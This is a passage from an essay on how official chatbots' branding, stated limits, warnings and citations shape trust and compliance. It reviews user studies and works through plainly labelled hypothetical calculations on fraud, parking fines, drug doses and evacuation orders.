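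But removing the crest could help impostors. In the earlier invented example, where 60% of messages were genuine and the crest appeared on all of these and on 80% of the fakes, a crested message had about a 65% chance of being genuine. Suppose a new law removed the crest from the ministry's chatbot, which sends half of the genuine messages. Fraudsters would ignore the law. The chance that a crested message was genuine would fall to

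(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.30 / 0.62, or about 48%.

A message without the crest would now be genuine with a probability of

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.30 / 0.38, or about 79%.

The crest would have become a warning sign, but most people would not know this and would keep trusting it. Some would also ignore the chatbot's genuine messages because those looked unofficial.

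This is a strong argument against hiding who runs a chatbot, but a weaker one against regulating what else the branding implies. A law could require an official chatbot to identify its owner verifiably, such as through a protected web address or a digital credential, and to state what the owner has authorised it to do. The Commission's guidance on agents already covers part of this. The ministry would keep its name on the housing page and add that the chatbot can explain deadlines but cannot set or extend them.

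Nobody has measured how many people act on a wrong answer from an official chatbot because of its crest, so such a rule would be easier to justify on present evidence than a ban on crests. It would also preserve the information people need to recognise the real service. Fraudsters could copy the statement of limits as easily as the crest, so protection against them would have to come from the address or credential.

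## How deployers can limit the authority their AI appears to have

The law leaves a ministry largely free to decide how official its chatbot looks. The ministry can keep the chatbot from seeming too authoritative by deciding what it may do, presenting it accordingly, and making its answers easy to check. Most deployers also add a warning that the AI can make mistakes, but the evidence that such warnings work is mixed.

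### Stating what the system may do

A deployer can allow its system to inform, recommend, decide or command. For the housing ministry's chatbot, the difference would show in sentences like these:

| Role | What the chatbot might write | Power the ministry must have delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | "The published deadline is 14 March." | Reporting published rules |
| Recommend | "You should probably apply online, because the post is slow." | Advising on individual cases |
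| Decide | "Your new deadline is 31 March." | Changing a claimant's deadline |
| Command | "Send your bank statements by Friday." | Demanding evidence |

If a ministry wants its chatbot only to give information, it should build that limit into the software rather than rely on instructions to the model, which language models sometimes ignore. It would be safer to send every decision from the case-management system and give the chatbot no way to change anything there.

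The ministry should also state this limit where users will see it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) found in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* that people respond much more to information about a chatbot's purpose than to a label that identifies it as AI. They had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. The conversation moved people's views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. When people also read what the chatbot was trying to do and how, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

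The AI label probably failed because at least 98% of participants knew they had talked to an AI even without it. But the fuller notice also revealed that the chatbot had instructions to hide its goal, which would make most people suspicious. A plain statement that a chatbot cannot extend deadlines is much less alarming, so it might have a smaller effect. The experiment also measured opinions about policies, not whether people followed instructions.

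### Matching the name, crest and tone to the role

A chatbot that only gives information should have a name like "Housing benefit information", not "Housing Benefit Officer". In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues gave 1,059 people in Germany the same information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, attributed to either a chatbot or a human scientist. On a seven-point scale, people rated the scientist's trustworthiness at 5.64 and the chatbot's at 5.11. A chatbot with a professor's name might gain some of that advantage without becoming any more accurate.

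Even the way text appears on the screen can add credibility. In the same experiment, some people saw the conversation appear gradually, with typing indicators, while others saw all the text at once under headings. People found the gradual version more objective and its source more trustworthy, although the researchers had expected it to seem less objective. The headings may explain part of the difference, but deployers should allow for the possibility that a typing animation makes their AI seem more credible.

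There is less evidence about the crest itself. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on how people handle wrong answers from AI systems, especially systems that institutions offer. They suggest that a branded interface may make it harder for users to judge how far to rely on a system, but note that researchers have hardly studied this. They also point out that institutions often undo their own warnings by advertising a tool as reliable or already checked. If a ministry launches its chatbot with a promise of "answers you can trust", a small disclaimer is unlikely to cancel that promise.

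The chatbot should inform people rather than tell them what to do, unless the institution means to give an order. In Milgram's experiments, people rarely gave severe shocks without direct orders. A system can still be useful with a softer tone. In one laboratory study, a robot persuaded people more easily as a peer than as an authority.

Asking questions can also help people judge for themselves. MIT News describes a Media Lab project on AI and the accuracy of news, in which chatbots that asked guiding questions slowed people down at first but were associated with better independent judgment later. Chatbots that gave direct answers were more likely to make people reliant on them. But a man who wants to know a deadline does not want to be taught how to find it. The ministry's chatbot would do better to ask only for the information it needs, such as whether he is self-employed, and then show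 him the rule.

### Marking what binds the institution

Claimants need to know which of a chatbot's statements are binding on the ministry. The ministry could give every binding decision a reference number, a date and the name of the responsible office, and label everything else as information. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know which part of the airline's website to believe. With a visible distinction, claimants could reasonably be expected to know which statements to rely on.

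The ministry could also promise to honour some of the chatbot's answers, where the law allows it. For example, it could accept a late form from anyone whose saved conversation shows that the chatbot gave the wrong deadline. This would give claimants the recourse they hope for and give the ministry a reason to fix errors quickly. But it would also give the chatbot more authority, so it makes sense only for subjects where the ministry has tested the answers thoroughly.

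Every answer about a rule should link to the official text so that people can check it. Blanchard and colleagues report that, in earlier research, source citations reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, while explanations without sources increased their reliance on both right and wrong answers. This may be because an explanation can make an answer feel complete.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar result for chatbots that analyse data. Readers could open a citation to see the steps behind each claim in a small window. Compared with no explanation, these citations made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect ones less accurate. Few design measures have improved people's judgments of both correct and incorrect claims, though these experiments measured how accurate the claims seemed, not what people did.

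Links only help people who use them. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study in which the click rate on references was about 12% for ChatGPT, which had the highest engagement of the systems tested. About 22% hovered over a reference to see a preview. Users were highly satisfied with the answers, even from systems whose references were less accurate. The ministry should put the relevant sentence of the regulations directly in the answer, with the link beside it. The man with the form would then see "14 March" in the official text without clicking, and might notice that the chatbot had written "31 March".

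Some people will need human help to resolve the contradiction. The chatbot should offer, alongside its answer, a way to contact someone who has the power to correct mistakes. Claimants also need a dated copy of the conversation, because they may want to contest a decision based on the chatbot's answer, and the chatbot may word that answer differently next time.

An adviser working on a housing benefit question should check the regulations before reading the chatbot's answer, because a busy adviser could be misled by errors in it, as even trained physicians can be. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI, could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free ones.

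### Confirming a message through a familiar channel

Fraudsters can also send messages in the ministry's name, so the ministry should let people confirm a message through a channel they already use, such as their online account or the telephone number on an old letter. A number or link in the message itself doesn't help, because a fraudster would include one too.

In the earlier invented example, a message with the ministry's crest had about a 65% chance of being genuine when fraud was common. Suppose every genuine message also appears in the claimant's account, and fraudsters manage to place only 1% of theirs there. If the man finds the message in his account, the probability that it is genuine is

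0.65 / (0.65 + 0.35 × 0.01) = 0.65 / 0.6535, or about 99.5%.

This check tells him far more than the crest does, but it confirms only the sender, not the accuracy of the chatbot's answer.

The calculation also holds only if people make the check. Some will not have an account, and others will not want to wait on the telephone. A short code that people could type into the ministry's website might help, if they go to the site themselves instead of following a link. The ministry should try this with real claimants before relying on it.

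### Experiments on warnings and disclaimers

A warning is easier to add than any of these measures, which may be why so many chatbots have one. Greussing and colleagues tested a disclaimer on 508 people in Germany in October 2023. Participants read a conversation in which a chatbot called ChatAI answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some first read a disclaimer saying that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its answers might be of poor quality.

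The disclaimer lowered trust in the chatbot by about 0.14 standard deviations, which could be due to chance, and had a similarly small effect on the credibility of its answers. It lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity by about 0.2, less than the 0.3 that the researchers had chosen in advance as the smallest effect worth counting. Fifty-five percent of participants wrongly answered a question about whether they had received information on the data sources, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

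All the sunscreen information in the experiment was correct, so a disclaimer that reduced trust would have made people doubt good advice. The experiment therefore can't show whether a disclaimer protects people from bad advice. To test that, researchers need to record whether people follow the advice, preferably when some of it is wrong.

In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) asked 186 medical students to choose between two diagnoses for each of three ambiguous cases. The students then read feedback attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the diagnosis they had rejected. They changed their answers 15.3% of the time without a warning and 15.9% of the time with one.

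The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have halved the odds of switching or more than doubled them. The students also took little notice of ChatGPT to begin with, so there was little influence for the warning to reduce. People who trust a ministry's chatbot more than these students trusted ChatGPT might react differently.

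Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, got a more encouraging result with 400 people. Participants answered difficult logic questions, saw advice from a language model that was wrong about half the time, and then answered again. The researchers compared ordinary advice with three alternatives. One added a sentence reminding people to verify the information, another highlighted words the model was unsure of, and another gave the reasoning without the final answer. When the advice differed from a person's first answer, people switched to it at these rates:

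| Form of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 37% |

With the disclaimer, people followed wrong advice less often, by 12 percentage points, a borderline result (p = 0.05), and there was no sign that they rejected more of the right advice. The other two designs reduced it by more, but people may also have followed less of the right advice. When participants estimated the number of beans in a jar, none of the designs reliably made them better at telling good advice from bad.

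These participants had already worked out their own answer, which gave them a reason to question the advice. The man with the housing form has no date in mind when he asks, so a reminder to verify the answer may help him less unless the official text is in front of him.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) provides the clearest evidence in favour of warnings. Participants sorted images of tissue samples by whether most of the cells were dark or light, with advice from a supposed AI. The advice was right for 50 of the 60 samples, but always wrong for one mixture of colours. In an experiment with 175 students, those who read at the start that 20% of the advice was wrong made fewer mistakes on that mixture than those who read nothing about accuracy. The difference was reliable only in the later part of the AI-assisted task, because students without the warning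 followed the bad advice more and more.

Other students read the same fact stated as 80% of the advice being correct. According to the abstract, emphasising errors worked better than emphasising accuracy, but the direct comparison between these two groups showed no reliable difference. In a later experiment, a general warning about AI errors and biases also helped, but people who had AI advice and the warning still made more mistakes than people who worked alone. Everyone could see the right answer in the image, so they could catch errors much more easily than someone asking about a deadline.

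The AI's errors in these experiments all fell in one category, as a real chatbot's might. A ministry that finds its chatbot is often wrong about self-employed claimants should tell users so, or stop it from answering questions about those claimants. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. They thought it more promising to tell people where a system tends to fail, which had helped users catch errors in three kinds of task.

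*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence labels, percentages and sources with 5,151 people. These had small effects on people's impressions of a chatbot, and the effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. In separate interviews, some people thought a percentage meant the chance that the answer was correct, and others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate. A ministry that shows a confidence figure beside each answer should explain what the figure measures.

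Deployers that want their AI's answers to carry a warning have to add it themselves, because they can't count on the model to do it. eMarketer's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* reports that only 1% of AI answers to health questions in 2025 included a statement that the system was not qualified to give medical advice.

### Why a warning at login may do little

Many institutions warn people only once, at login, that the AI can make mistakes. A German university did this with its chatbot, and the UK's Government Digital Service found that a warning on GOV.UK Chat's start page was ineffective. People see these warnings before they have any answer to doubt. If the chatbot later gives them a wrong deadline, they may have forgotten the warning or never read it.

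The warning is also the same for every answer, so it can't help users tell a right answer from a wrong one. If one answer in ten is wrong, a person who checks them all will find nothing wrong nine times out of ten, and may soon stop checking. Bo and colleagues raise this problem, known as alarm fatigue, and suggest that disclaimers may work best for new users and short conversations. That could explain why a warning at the start helped in Vicente and Matute's experiments, where people began the task soon after reading it.

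Showing the warning more often also has drawbacks. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which people paid less attention to repeated warnings, although changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that some users may take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trust the system more because of it. A ministry's crest might strengthen that impression, since people may already expect a ministry to be candid.

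*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026), a two-week trial with 45 frequent chatbot users, found no clear change in what people did when they saw warnings about particular answers. A browser tool checked every answer for problems such as overconfidence and invented facts. In the first week it recorded the problems without showing them, and in the second it displayed a warning under the answer. Afterwards, 44 of the 45 users said the tool had made them more aware of potential harms. But they asked for a source, checked a fact or challenged the chatbot after only 10.8% of visible warnings, compared with 8.7% of hidden ones, and the difference could be due to chance.

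The tool may have warned people too often, since it flagged about 44% of answers. Under the rest it displayed "No issues detected", which meant only that it had not found any of the problems on its list. One user wrote that this message "makes me trust the information more". A ministry should be careful with green ticks and "checked" badges, which people could read as a guarantee.

### An invented test of the crest

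A deployer can test how its crest affects compliance before launch. The housing ministry could adapt the design proposed earlier for testing an institution's name, using a simulation in which participants help residents of an invented town. Each participant would get nine right answers and one deliberately wrong one, and a random half would see the crest on the page. At the end, the ministry would tell everyone which answer was wrong.

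The ministry should test the service with people even if it already knows how accurate the model is. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study of 1,298 people in which language models alone identified the relevant medical conditions in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public using the same models identified them in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using their usual sources. The simulation should also record whether participants doubted an answer, whether they opened the official rules, and what they finally chose, since people can doubt an answer and still follow it.

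Suppose the results are:

| | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Without the crest | 70% | 40% |
| With the crest | 85% | 60% |

If 10% of the real chatbot's answers are wrong, then 900 of every 1,000 are right and 100 are wrong. The crest adds

900 × (0.85 − 0.70) = 135 right actions and

100 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 20 wrong ones.

The crest does more good than harm only if the harm from a wrong action is less than 135 / 20 = 6.75 times the benefit of a right one, both measured against what people would have done if they had ignored the answer.

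The crest passes this test when mistakes do little harm, even though it makes people slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. People follow right answers 30 percentage points more often than wrong ones without the crest, and 25 points more often with it. The crest still helps because most answers are right. If the ministry halved the error rate to 5%, the limit would rise from 6.75 to 14.25, and if the rate doubled to 20%, the limit would fall to 3.

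A small test would give only an imprecise limit. With 100 people in each group, the 20-point rise in people following wrong answers would have a 95% interval from about 6 to 34 points. Even if the ministry knew the 15-point rise exactly, the limit could be anywhere from about 4 to 21. With 1,000 people in each group, the limit would be between about 5.6 and 8.6.

### Parking rules and drug doses

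Suppose a town council runs a chatbot about parking and gets the same results. A driver who follows a right answer saves £10 in time and parking charges, and one who follows a wrong answer pays a £50 fine. The wrong action costs five times what the right one gains, so the crest is worth having. For every 1,000 answers, it produces a net benefit of

135 × £10 − 20 × £50 = £350.

If the fine were £70, the crest would instead cause a net loss of £50. The council could avoid this by cancelling fines for drivers who can show they followed its chatbot's advice. Cancelling fines would not help if the chatbot told people to park in front of a fire station, so the council should test questions about dangerous places separately.

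Now suppose a hospital's chatbot answers questions about drug doses. Following a right answer saves a patient a £10 phone call to a pharmacist, while following a wrong one causes harm valued at £10,000 on average. If the test results were the same, the crest would cause a net loss of nearly £200,000 for every 1,000 answers.

The hospital could justify the crest only if fewer than about one answer in 1,330 were wrong. To be reasonably sure of that, it would have to test the chatbot on about 4,000 questions without finding a mistake. Removing the crest would not make the service safe, because people who didn't see it still followed 40% of the wrong answers. The hospital would do better to have the chatbot show the patient's prescription word for word and pass any question about changing the dose to a pharmacist.

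Following a correct answer about medicines can sometimes do far more for a patient than save them a phone call. If a patient asks whether to take a second dose of a dangerous drug, following a correct "no" might save their life. A hospital that weakened its branding everywhere could lose some of these benefits, so it should estimate the benefits and harms of doing so for each type of question. Warren and colleagues found that people were sceptical of medical answers with or without confidence and source indicators, so patients may already be inclined to ignore some good advice.

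### Evacuation orders and fakes

Weaker branding could be deadly in an emergency. Suppose officials order 10,000 households to evacuate, and the crest raises the share that leave from 70% to 85%, as it did for right answers in the invented test. Removing the crest would leave 1,500 more households in danger. A family that evacuates unnecessarily usually has a miserable night and loses some money, which is far less harm than a necessary evacuation can prevent. A genuine order to leave should therefore carry every mark of authority the institution has.

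One reason to match a chatbot's branding to its role is that some messages it delivers, such as evacuation orders, are commands. The chatbot should show an evacuation order exactly as the responsible officials wrote it, with their crest, the area it covers and the time they issued it. It should not paraphrase the order or soften it with a general warning that AI can make mistakes.

The risks are reversed when a chatbot tells people they can stay. If that answer is wrong, following it could kill them, while ignoring it means spending a night away from home. An official chatbot should therefore never tell residents they are safe just because it has found no evacuation order for their street. It should say that it can't confirm whether they need to leave, and direct them to the officials who can.

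Reserving the strongest branding for real orders may also help people notice them. If a ministry uses red banners and commands for reminders about routine forms, people may learn to ignore both, as they do with repeated warnings. This is a plausible inference from the research on warnings, but an emergency service would need to test it in drills before relying on it.

Weaker branding could also make fakes harder to spot, as the earlier calculation about removing the crest showed, so the ministry should keep its name and protected web address on every genuine service, including chatbots that only give information. It can still remove the officer's title and the commanding tone, because people don't need either to tell who runs the service.

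Fraudsters will copy whatever style the ministry reserves for its most serious messages, so people must be able to confirm each binding decision or order through a familiar channel. In an emergency, that could be local radio or an official phone alert, but people who can see a fire should leave without waiting for confirmation. For ordinary services, the ministry could also follow the FTC's example and tell the public what its chatbot will never do, such as ask for a password.
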